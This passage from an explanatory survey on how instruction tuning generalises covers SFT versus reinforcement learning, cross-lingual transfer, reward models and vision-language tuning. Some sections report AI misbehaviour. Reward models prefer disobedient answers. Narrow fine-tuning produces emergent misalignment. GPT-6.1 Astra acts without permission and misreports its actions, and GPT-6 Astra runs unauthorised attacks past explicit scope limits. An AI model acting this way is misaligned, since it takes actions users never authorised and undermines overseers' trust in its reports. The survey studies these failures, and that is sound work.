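One task was a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The prompt included the rule for face cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A jack, a six and two fours make 24 as 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different solution, such as 4 × (11 − 6) + 4. The other task was to navigate city streets. The model learned to give compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

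Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same amount of computation. The scores are percentages, and for navigation with new direction words they are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Change between training and test | Starting model | After further SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
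| New card values, cards shown in an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red suits instead of black, with images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York, with images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT lowered every score, while reinforcement learning raised them all. But the gains in the card game with new values were small and depended on letting the model try again after feedback from the checking program. In the text version, reinforcement learning added 0.48 points with one attempt and 5.99 with ten.

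Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first. Without it, the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a result to reward. After too much SFT, however, reinforcement learning could not recover performance on the new rule.

These experiments used one task at a time, with one fixed rule in the prompt, whereas FLAN used a varied mixture of tasks. The results are good evidence about SFT on narrow data, but they don't show that instruction tuning on many tasks leads only to memorisation.

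### Why supervised fine-tuning failed

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reproduced the failure and found its cause by giving the models new instructions but scoring their answers by the old rules. The SFT models did almost as well as they had in training. They could still play the game but ignored the new instructions, probably because the instructions had never changed during training.

This would explain why the same researchers got better results by varying the prompts. In the puzzle Sokoban, they replaced the four action names in each training example with random words, which the prompt defined. Success on the test with the old scoring then collapsed, as it should. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the answers also helped with harder puzzles, such as larger grids. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning.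 However, the step-by-step answers came from a model already trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the gains from SFT may have depended on that earlier training.

Short training can also hide generalisation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at maths but gained little on some other tests and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints.

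Repetition mattered more than the number of different problems. With equal training steps and batch size, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, and one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Similarly, human ratings of OpenAI's InstructGPT kept improving long after the loss gave reason to stop training. But eight passes through the 2,500 problems lowered the IFEval score of InternLM2.5, another base model, from 51.1% to 46.9%. Ren and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without reasoning any better.

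Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, point to the difficulty of the training examples as an explanation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns almost nothing from that question. GRPO therefore skips the easiest and hardest questions automatically, while SFT trains on all of them.

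To test this idea, they used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on sets of images of different difficulty. Training on hard images raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%, but lowered it on artistic renditions from 57.3% to 43.3%. Images of medium difficulty raised both scores, to 85.5% and 58.7%. The effect was much weaker when the task was to locate an object from a description, where hard examples changed each of the two scores on unfamiliar data by less than one point. Difficulty is probably one of several causes.

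*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a very simple model trained for a single step, that SFT generalises to new problems if their solution methods were common enough in the training data. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it explores and learns a more balanced set of answers. A developer who can supply that balance directly may need less exploration.

### Transfer to other languages

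OpenAI illustrated InstructGPT's ability in other languages with a few examples, such as a story in French. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of transfer in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022). They fine-tuned BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model pretrained on 46 languages, and mT5, a multilingual version of T5. They called the resulting models BLOOMZ and mT0.

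One version of BLOOMZ was fine-tuned only on T0's English data, yet it improved on BLOOM by more than 50% at choosing the ending of a passage in several languages. Its fine-tuning included no tasks of this type. BLOOM scored near chance with the untuned prompts in this test, so better prompts might have reduced the difference. Adding fine-tuning tasks in other languages, still with English instructions, improved the results further.

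Performance rose even in languages that the developers had not meant to include at any stage. Thai, for instance, made up about 0.006% of the pretraining text that the team sampled. That would be about 20 million tokens in the whole collection, which is tiny for pretraining but not zero.

All of these results used English instructions. The next table shows results with instructions machine-translated into the language of the test item. BLOOMZ-MT is a version also trained on translated instructions. Guessing gives 33% on entailment and 50% on the other tests.

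| Held-out task | BLOOMZ, English instructions | BLOOMZ, translated | BLOOMZ-MT, English instructions | BLOOMZ-MT, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 53.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 | 41.2 |
| Cause or effect of an event | 72.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| End of a story | 81.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 60.1 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 |

The language of the instruction made little difference on three of the tasks, but on entailment, translating the instruction removed most of BLOOMZ's advantage over guessing. Poor translation explains only a small part of this, since instructions translated by people raised the score only to 40.4. Perhaps the instruction's wording matters more for entailment because nothing else in the prompt makes the task obvious, whereas an unfinished story clearly needs an ending, whatever language the instruction is in.

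These results are good evidence that tuning in one language helps in others. They don't fully test the ability that OpenAI's examples illustrated, because these four tasks only required the models to choose among given answers, which is a different skill from writing a good story in French.

### Reward models where people cannot check the answers

RLHF relies on a reward model, which people can train only on answers they can judge. Developers may still want to use it on harder material, such as research beyond the judges' knowledge, where nobody can measure its accuracy directly. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, therefore looked for analogies among tasks people can check. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets, in which a reward model must choose the response that follows the instruction.

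A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model tuned on Python programming chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. This score doesn't show which quality the model learned to reward, because a good answer usually follows the instruction, is true, and sounds like ordinary helpful text. A reward model could learn any one of these and still do well.

The team wrote other tests to separate these qualities. In one, the prompt tells the model not to do something but mentions that the model would receive $100 for doing it. Reward models often preferred the disobedient response. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones. Across all 69 pairs, average accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

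The reward model's choices matched a much cruder rule more closely than they matched the right answers. This rule needs no fine-tuning and picks the response with the lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the pretrained model. For a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to an instruction $I$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid I) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid I, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\Big).$$

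Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. The reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of the test items. Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the model had learned the rule as a shortcut from its training data. They suspect instead that fine-tuning more easily picks out features that are common in pretraining text.

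Larger models did better on ordinary changes of subject but, on average, no better on tests that separate instruction following from behaviours that usually accompany it. The best of the methods that read the model's internal activations beat standard fine-tuning on 15 especially difficult pairs, but it was close to chance or worse on six of them.

The team chose those 15 pairs because models did badly on them, and the LLaMA models are now old. But the general problem still applies to checks like OpenAI's test of its reward model on new contractors, which could not show whether the model rewarded instruction following or something that usually accompanies it.

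### Harmful behaviour that spreads

Ordinary further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, as Ren and colleagues found even with maths problems as the training data.

Emergent misalignment is a more surprising effect, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues showed that this can happen after training on code with security flaws. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

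The comparison with an aligned version of the model shows that behaviour changed a great deal, but not which property of the data caused the change. To identify that property, a researcher would also need a control model tuned on sound financial advice.

One possible explanation is that the training makes the model less honest in general. The same researchers tested something close to this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes. Adding a vector associated with honesty, taken from the aligned model, raised the MASK score to 74.6–79.4%, above the original level, but lowered the misaligned rate only to 20.8–24.2%. Dishonesty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

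Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked at the training process and at what the model had learned beforehand. They found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. Three of their results bear on the cause:

- Changing the learning schedule did not produce a strong version that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The spread is probably not an accident of one schedule.
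- The activations that the test questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning could predict the alignment scores afterwards. This suggests that earlier training helps to determine which answers go wrong.
- Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in partly similar ways, which would be expected if one internal change affected both.

These explanations are compatible. Training on narrow data could change the model's behaviour generally, while its earlier training determines where the change has most effect. But the last two results are correlations, so they don't establish that either factor causes the harm.

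### Staying within instructions in late 2026

The best models now satisfy most of IFBench's checkable constraints. Agents face a different difficulty, because they must keep to the user's limits at every step of long tasks that involve outside tools.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint reports in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

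The model had improved in another way, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains hard to balance this persistence against staying within the permitted scope. Users want both, but a reward for finishing the task could easily favour persistence.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated cybersecurity tests, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model kept attacking after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and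 then took it anyway, for instance because the action seemed harmless.

OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The rates therefore don't show how often the public version oversteps its limits. The runs with explicit instructions still show clear failures to follow them, and misunderstanding cannot explain the cases where the model had correctly identified the limit.

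None of these accounts attributes the failures to instruction tuning. OpenAI plans to investigate what made GPT-6.1 Astra worse at staying within its limits.

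## Does instruction tuning also generalise when the tasks include images?

Instruction tuning on image tasks usually improves a model's performance on image tasks that were not in its training, and a wider variety of training tasks helps, as it does with text. The evidence is weaker than for text because some of the "new" tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and a model can answer some questions about images without using the image.

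Researchers have adapted both approaches to images. Some rewrote labelled image datasets as instructions, as FLAN did with text. Others trained models on open-ended questions with full-sentence answers, although a language model wrote these instead of people.

### Labelled image datasets as instructions

Xu, Shen and Huang (2022), in *MultiInstruct*, converted 21 datasets into 62 tasks and wrote five instructions for each task. They used the training tasks to fine-tune OFA, a model pretrained on images and text together. OFA can answer a question in words or with tokens that give the coordinates of a region of the image.

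The team held out nine tasks. They also trained a second version on the same data, with each task's name in place of its instruction, to separate the effect of instructions from the effect of training on many tasks. The table shows results for six of the nine. Scores are accuracies, except for text extraction, which uses ROUGE-L. The first and last columns are averages over five instructions.

| Held-out task | Untuned OFA | Trained with task names | Trained with instructions |
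|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: a statement about spatial relations | 35.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| True or false: a statement about a picture (NLVR) | 52.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Commonsense questions about a scene | 0.4 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| Questions answered with a region (Grounded VQA) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.2 |
| Extracting text from an image | 17.6 | 36.3 | 62.4 |
| Naming the type of disaster shown | 9.6 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

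Instruction tuning raised the average score on all nine tasks. Instructions had the clearest advantage over task names on Grounded VQA, where the answer takes an unusual form. On the two true-or-false tasks, the tuned model scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from producing the kind of answer the task requires, as Kung and Peng found with text.

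Xu and colleagues report that instructions beat task names on all nine tasks, but this is true only for the best of the five instructions. On average over the five, task names did better on disaster types and slightly better on visual entailment.

In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) tested generalisation with larger language models. They collected 26 datasets in 11 categories, trained on 13 and tested on the other 13. Eight of the test datasets belong to four categories that they kept out of training: visual reasoning, questions about videos, conversations about an image, and image classification. The other five belong to categories used in training, such as captioning.

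InstructBLIP builds on BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model through a module called the Q-Former. The Q-Former uses a fixed number of learned vectors to select information from the encoder's output. In BLIP-2 it selects the same information whatever the question. Dai and colleagues gave the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model, so that the Q-Former can select different features of the same photograph for a question about a shop sign and one about the weather. They trained only the Q-Former and left the encoder and the language model unchanged.

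They also needed a rule for balancing datasets. Where FLAN capped the size of each dataset, InstructBLIP draws from dataset $d$, which has $S_d$ examples, with probability

$$p_d = \frac{\sqrt{S_d}}{\sum_i \sqrt{S_i}},$$

apart from a few manual adjustments. With datasets of 1,000,000 and 10,000 examples, the smaller one supplies 9% of the training examples instead of 1%.

The team used two families of language model as the backbone: FlanT5 (the Flan-T5 of earlier sections), tuned mainly on converted datasets, and Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned on chatbot conversations. Each cell below shows BLIP-2's score, then InstructBLIP's. The scores are accuracies, except for Visual Dialog, whose score reflects how highly the model ranks the right reply.

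| Held-out dataset | Category in training? | FlanT5, 11 billion parameters | Vicuna, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, questions with images | Yes | 64.5 → 70.6 | 61.0 → 63.1 |
| TextVQA, reading text in images | Yes | 44.1 → 46.6 | 42.5 → 50.7 |
| IconQA, abstract diagrams | No | 45.4 → 51.2 | 40.6 → 44.8 |
| VSR, spatial relations | No | 68.2 → 65.6 | 50.9 → 52.1 |
| Visual Dialog | No | 46.9 → 48.5 | 45.1 → 45.4 |
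| iVQA, questions about videos | No | 45.8 → 53.8 | 23.5 → 51.0 |

The gains in withheld categories replicate FLAN's main result, but they are uneven. According to the abstract, InstructBLIP had the best zero-shot score on all 13 datasets, but BLIP-2 with the larger FlanT5 beat every version of it on VSR. The largest gains were on videos, a category that is less new than it sounds because the model received four still frames from each video and had trained on many questions about still images.

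At least some of the improvement goes beyond learning the answer format. For IconQA and ScienceQA, the team used the most probable candidate from a list as the model's answer, so a model could not lose marks for giving an answer outside the list.

### Whether the instructions mattered

Dai and colleagues repeated FLAN's comparison using the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5, training one version on bare inputs and another on inputs with dataset tags. Both did about as well as InstructBLIP on held-in datasets, but they only matched the original BLIP-2 on held-out ones. This favours instructions more clearly than FLAN's result, where the tagged model did as well as the instruction-tuned one on entailment.

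InstructBLIP's design may make instructions more important, because they also determine what the Q-Former selects from the image. When the team withheld the instruction from the Q-Former, the same FlanT5 model lost almost all of its advantage over BLIP-2 on IconQA. It scored below BLIP-2 on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. It kept slightly more than half of its advantage on ScienceQA and iVQA.

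The language model stayed fixed, so it could not have become better at following instructions. Training instead changed the visual information it received. InstructBLIP therefore shows that instruction tuning can generalise across image tasks, but in a different way from FLAN.

Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on individual datasets and found that FlanT5 was better at multiple-choice questions and Vicuna at open-ended ones. They attribute this mainly to the backbones' earlier training data. This explanation fits the text-only comparisons of converted and conversational data, although FlanT5 and Vicuna also differ in architecture and pretraining.

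### Conversations from a model that could not see the image

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, created the best-known conversational dataset and used it to train a model called LLaVA. They generated the data with a text-only version of GPT-4, so in place of each photograph they gave it several captions and a list of the objects present and their coordinates.

In one example, the captions describe people trying to fit their luggage into a car in an underground car park. GPT-4 used the captions and the coordinates to write a question about the challenges the people face and an answer about the number of suitcases and backpacks. The answers are worded as if the writer could see the picture. In total, GPT-4 produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 items that require reasoning.

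LLaVA's training procedure relied on people far less than InstructGPT's did. People wrote only a few examples for GPT-4 to imitate, and nobody ranked the answers. The procedure is closer to *Self-Instruct*, where GPT-3 generated the instructions. LLaVA learned what GPT-4 would say about a described scene, which may not be what a user wants to know about a picture. A later version, LLaVA-RLHF, added preference training, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024).

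LLaVA uses Vicuna as its language model and a single layer as its connector. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the connector and Vicuna together on data generated by GPT-4.

GPT-4 scored LLaVA's answers against answers that GPT-4 itself had written from descriptions of the images. On 90 questions, instruction tuning raised LLaVA's relative score from 21.5 to 85.1. Varying the type of data helped here too. Training on conversations alone gave 73.8, and adding 5% of the description examples and 10% of the reasoning examples raised this to 80.5 and also improved the answers to conversational questions.

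These scores are weak evidence of what people prefer. The test questions came from the same procedure as the training data, and GPT-4 wrote the training and reference answers and judged the results, all without access to the images. A second test used 60 questions about 24 more varied images, with descriptions prepared by people. LLaVA scored 67.3 and BLIP-2 scored 38.1, so the advantage is not limited to GPT-4's own questions. LLaVA still made basic mistakes, such as saying that a fridge with yogurt and strawberries contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt.

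*To See is to Believe* (2023) argues that writing instruction data from text descriptions of images limits what a model can learn about fine visual detail. It instead used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write the data.

### Combining short and long answers

The two recipes produced opposite faults. LLaVA did badly on tests that required one-word answers and tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. InstructBLIP could be far too brief. For example, it answered only "yes" when asked whether a picture of a man ironing on a moving car was unusual and told to explain in detail.

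Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, attribute the brevity partly to training prompts that did not specify the form of the answer. They train their model, LLaVA-1.5, on converted datasets as well as GPT-4's conversations. If a dataset has short answers, they end each question with a request for a single word or phrase. They train the backbone along with the connector, so the backbone can learn when to give short or long answers.

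The team made the changes one at a time. In the table, MME is a set of yes-or-no questions about images, scored in points. MM-Vet tests open-ended answers, which GPT-4 grades.

| Version, with each change added to the last | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Questions about images from one converted dataset | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Request for a short answer | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
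| Larger connector | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| More converted datasets, higher resolution and text-only conversations | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| Backbone with 13 billion parameters | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

The first converted dataset produced more than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on MME. LLaVA had seen few questions of this type, so some of the gain probably comes from the model no longer answering "yes" by default. The same dataset added only 2.2 points on MM-Vet. The larger backbone added 5.0 points there, almost as much as all the earlier changes together.

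LLaVA-1.5 also followed some format instructions that were not in its training data. When the prompt included an instruction to answer "Unanswerable" if the image didn't contain enough information, its accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. This suggests that its answers depended at least partly on the meaning of the instruction.

LLaVA-1.5 remains a common test model, for example in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026). *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) notes that conversations from GPT-4 make up only about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's visual instructions, so the model's success cannot be attributed to conversational data alone.

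### What labelled tasks and GPT-4's answers each contribute

In *Vision-Flan*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained on the two kinds of data separately, one after the other. They assembled 187 tasks from labelled datasets, each with up to 10,000 examples and an instruction written by an annotator. The tasks range from naming an aircraft's manufacturer to answering questions about X-rays. Training on these tasks produced Vision-Flan Base. Training that model further on just 1,000 examples generated by GPT-4, taken from the LLaVA data, produced Vision-Flan Chat.

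The models in the table share LLaVA-1.5's architecture and 13-billion-parameter backbone. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The LLaVA project's LLaVA-Bench tests open-ended answers, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture.

| Model | MMBench | MME | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.7 | 1531.3 | 70.7 | 83.6 |
| Vision-Flan Base | 69.8 | 1537.8 | 38.5 | 85.9 |
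| Vision-Flan Chat | 67.6 | 1490.6 | 78.3 | 86.1 |
| Both kinds mixed, 1,000 GPT-4 examples | – | 1364.0 | 52.7 | – |
| Both kinds mixed, 158,000 GPT-4 examples | – | 1317.9 | 63.9 | – |

Training on labelled tasks produced most of the ability measured by MMBench and MME, and training on GPT-4's answers mainly changed the style of the responses. Vision-Flan Base, which was trained without any conversational data, did slightly better than LLaVA-1.5 on these two tests. It did badly on LLaVA-Bench because its answers were too short. Training on a thousand of GPT-4's conversational examples was enough to correct this, and using more lowered the score. LIMA had a similar result, in which 1,000 examples turned a pretrained model into a decent assistant.

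Training order also mattered. Mixing the same 1,000 examples into the labelled data gave a much lower LLaVA-Bench score than adding them afterwards. OLMo 2's developers similarly use FLAN data before conversational fine-tuning.

GPT-4 is the judge in LLaVA-Bench, which Xu and colleagues describe as a measure of alignment with human preferences. A model that learns its style from GPT-4's answers has an obvious advantage on such a test. It is unknown whether people would have preferred Vision-Flan Chat by as much.

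Large amounts of data from GPT-4 also increased hallucination. With more examples, the models answered "yes" more often on POPE, even for objects that weren't in the image. The smallest amounts seem safe, since 1,000 examples left the POPE score almost unchanged.

Liu and colleagues, who developed LLaVA-1.5, suggest instead that a model learns to hallucinate when its training answers mention details too small for it to make out. Their model invented fewer details when they increased the image resolution. The two explanations are compatible, since GPT-4's long answers contain many such details. However, higher resolution improved the 13-billion-parameter model's POPE scores by only half a point or less, so it probably does little to reduce the "yes" bias.

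Xu and colleagues also tested which part of the model learns. Training only the connector on the labelled tasks raised the MME score from 936 to 1107, while training only the language model raised it to 1496. They conclude that tuning mainly teaches the language model to interpret visual features. Better answer formatting could also explain some of this gain. All of these models kept the image encoder fixed. But in *Supervised Fine-tuning in turn Improves Visual Foundation Models*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found that tuning the encoder on tasks such as object detection can help with other visual tasks.

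### Number of tasks, wording and model size

The finding that more tasks help more than extra examples has held up well. With MultiInstruct, performance on held-out tasks rose as the team added clusters of training tasks, but the amount of data rose too. Vision-Flan provides a better test because its developers kept the total roughly fixed:

| Training data | MMBench | MME | POPE | MMMU, university-level questions |
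|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 10,000 examples each | 58.3 | 723.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| 187 tasks, 500 examples each | 58.8 | 1314.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| 20 tasks, 10,000 examples each | 58.8 | 897.3 | 83.4 | 31.8 |
| 187 tasks, 1,000 examples each | 63.5 | 1373.5 | 83.6 | 33.7 |

Training on more tasks improved every score, but only the gains on MME and one of the gains on MMBench were large. The MME gain is unlikely to come only from learning to answer yes-or-no questions, because POPE has the same format and its score improved much less. These tests measure generalisation less strictly than FLAN's did, because the team doesn't report removing similar tasks from the training data.

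Extra examples again mattered less. LLaVA-1.5 kept more than 98% of its performance when Liu and colleagues trained it on a random half of its data. *SVIT* (2023) used GPT-4 to generate 4.2 million examples, but Xu and colleagues count only four kinds of task among them.

Varying the wording of instructions helped more than it had for FLAN. OFA averaged 42.8 on held-out tasks when trained with one instruction per task and 47.8 with five. Its scores also varied less between wordings. The MultiInstruct team measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of a task's scores across instructions by their mean, then averaging over tasks. Scores of 40, 50 and 60, for example, give 16%. Training with five instructions lowered the figure from 24.6% to 10.5%. These results agree with what Sanh and colleagues found for T0.

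The harm that Wei and colleagues saw in small models did not recur in InstructBLIP. The version with the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 improved more than the 11-billion-parameter version on 8 of the 13 held-out datasets. But this does not test their explanation that small models have limited capacity, because InstructBLIP's language models were frozen during tuning and had already been instruction-tuned. MultiInstruct used only one model size. None of these experiments compared small language models before and after the models themselves were tuned on images.

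### When a model ignores the image

The main doubt with text was whether models used the instructions, but with images a model can also follow the instruction and ignore the picture. In the LLaVA experiments, a text-only GPT-4 with two worked examples correctly answered 70.8% of the ScienceQA questions that come with an image. InstructBLIP's best zero-shot score on such questions, with access to the images, was 70.6%. A good score on ScienceQA is therefore weak evidence that a model used the images, though InstructBLIP may still have used them, since GPT-4 was a much stronger language model.

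Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, argue that the usual loss encourages this shortcut. It rewards the right answer whether the model gets it from the image or from what is typical of such questions. They therefore trained models to predict the instruction as well, as other researchers had proposed for text. For an image $v$ and an instruction $I$, this adds a new term to the loss:

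$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(I_i \mid v, I_{<i}).$$

A question about the colour of a man's shirt is easier to predict from a picture of a man in a shirt, so the new term rewards the model for using the picture. The team left out fixed phrases that have nothing to do with the image, such as requests for a short answer.

To measure how much a model relies on the image, they replaced it with random noise and compared the log-probability of the answer $y$:

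$$\text{VC} = \log p_\theta(y \mid v, I) - \log p_\theta(y \mid \text{noise}, I).$$

The visual contribution (VC) is 0.69 if the answer has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.4 with noise, and zero if the probability is 0.8 with either. The new loss raised VC by 9% in a model with a backbone of half a billion parameters.

Across five models, scores improved by up to 17.6% on captioning and up to 8.8% on tests of reading text, charts and documents, but by at most 1.5% on general questions about images. Some of the gain in reading may simply come from practice, because the instructions for one dataset contain text from the image and the model learns to predict them. A few scores fell, although Zhou and colleagues say that their method does better on all benchmarks. For example, the MME score of a model with a 3-billion-parameter backbone fell from 1475.5 to 1431.1.

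These studies paid less attention to whether models ignore the instruction. InstructBLIP's one-word reply about the man ironing is a clear case of this, while LLaVA-1.5's use of "Unanswerable" is some evidence that it follows instructions. None of the teams repeated Webson and Pavlick's experiment by giving a tuned model an image with a deliberately misleading instruction and measuring how often it did the wrong task.

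## Does instruction tuning on text alone improve performance on images?

Instruction tuning on text alone slightly improves a vision-language model's scores on images, but tuning on a mixture of text and images improves them much more. In the most direct experiment, text alone raised average scores on image tests by 3 to 4 points, and replacing a quarter of the text with image examples added another 10 to 12. Tuning on images alone weakens the backbone's abilities with text.

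### Why a skill learned from text could carry over

The backbone receives image features in the same form as text. Write $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the connector and $\theta$ for the backbone's parameters. For an image $v$ and an instruction $I$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid g(f(v)),\, I\big).$$

Tuning on text changes $\theta$, which the model also uses when the input includes an image. A backbone that has learned from text to choose from a list of options, or to solve a problem in steps, might do the same with information from an image. But text tuning doesn't change $f$ or $g$, so it cannot recover a detail missing from the encoder's output. It should help more with reasoning and the form of answers than with reading small print.

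Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) add in *MLAN* that instructions for text and image tasks often resemble each other. For example, in one text task the model sorts an item for sale into categories such as furniture, phones and cars, and in one image task it sorts pictured objects into categories such as beds, sinks and trainers. The similarity is only partial, since the image task also requires the model to recognise the objects.

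Experiments on pretraining give some support to this account. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, pretrained language models on different mixtures of text, turned each into a vision-language model in the same way, and tested them on 16 image benchmarks. Performance rose steadily as they increased the share of reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, up to about 75%. Text describing visible things also helped, but a small amount was enough. Reasoning text improved performance on image tasks that rely on reasoning with all three image encoders they tried, while results on perception tasks varied between encoders.

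Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from text pretraining, while perception depends more on the encoder and on visual instruction tuning. They checked this by removing parts of the tuning data. Removing the perception examples caused the largest losses, especially on general questions about images and on reading text and charts, while removing the reasoning examples had modest effects. The comparison is uneven because the data had 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples.

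The reasoning that carried over was also weak. Han and colleagues asked models to explain their answers about images, and a language model judged 4.5% of the explanations logically sound when the pretraining text contained no code reasoning and 9.5% when it contained only code reasoning. The explanations also became more than six times as long, which the team acknowledges may partly be a style learned from code. All of this concerns pretraining, so it makes transfer from text instructions plausible but does not test it.

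### Replacing image examples with text

Tu and colleagues tested instruction tuning itself. They connected an image encoder to the base (not instruction-tuned) versions of two Meta language models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They first trained the connector on 558,000 captioned images, then tuned each model on 186,000 examples, varying only the proportions of text and image examples. The text examples came from Super-NaturalInstructions and the image examples from Vision-Flan.

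The table shows averages over five image benchmarks (POPE, ScienceQA, MMMU, MME and MMBench) and eight text benchmarks. The mixtures with 6% and 25% text match the proportions used for LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1, another open vision-language model.

| Share of text in tuning data | 3B, image average | 3B, text average | 8B, image average | 8B, text average | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
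| No tuning | 42.59 | 58.81 | 49.61 | 66.52 | – |
| 0% | 57.61 | 55.14 | 54.77 | 63.08 | 122 million |
| 6% | 57.53 | 58.66 | 59.49 | 65.49 | 117 million |
| 25% | 58.57 | 63.18 | 62.58 | 67.76 | 101 million |
| 75% | 59.13 | 64.50 | 62.25 | 71.57 | 60 million |
| 100% | 46.95 | 64.89 | 52.55 | 72.05 | 38 million |

Models tuned on 75% text did about as well on images as those tuned on 25% text, although they trained on only a third as many images. They also did better on text. The text-heavy mixture needed 60 million training tokens instead of 101 million, because each image adds hundreds of tokens to an example.

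It is less clear that the text made up for the missing images. Every run used 186,000 examples, so no model was tuned on the same 46,500 image examples without the text. The extra images in the 25% mixture may have added little, as half of LLaVA-1.5's training data did.

The larger model provides better evidence that text helped. Replacing a quarter of its image examples with text raised its image average from 54.77 to 62.58, and training on fewer images is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly 8 points. The same replacement raised the smaller model's average by only 1 point. Tu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on a finer series of mixtures, and they describe a sharp improvement on both text and images with just 12.5% text. However, the smaller model's image averages in their table differ by only 1.6 points between 0% and 75% text.

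### Tuning on text alone

The models tuned only on text show the transfer most directly. Text tuning raised the smaller model's image average from 42.59 to 46.95, compared with 57.61 after tuning on images. It raised the larger model's from 49.61 to 52.55, compared with 54.77. The gain from text tuning was about 29% as large as the gain from image tuning in the smaller model and 57% as large in the larger one.

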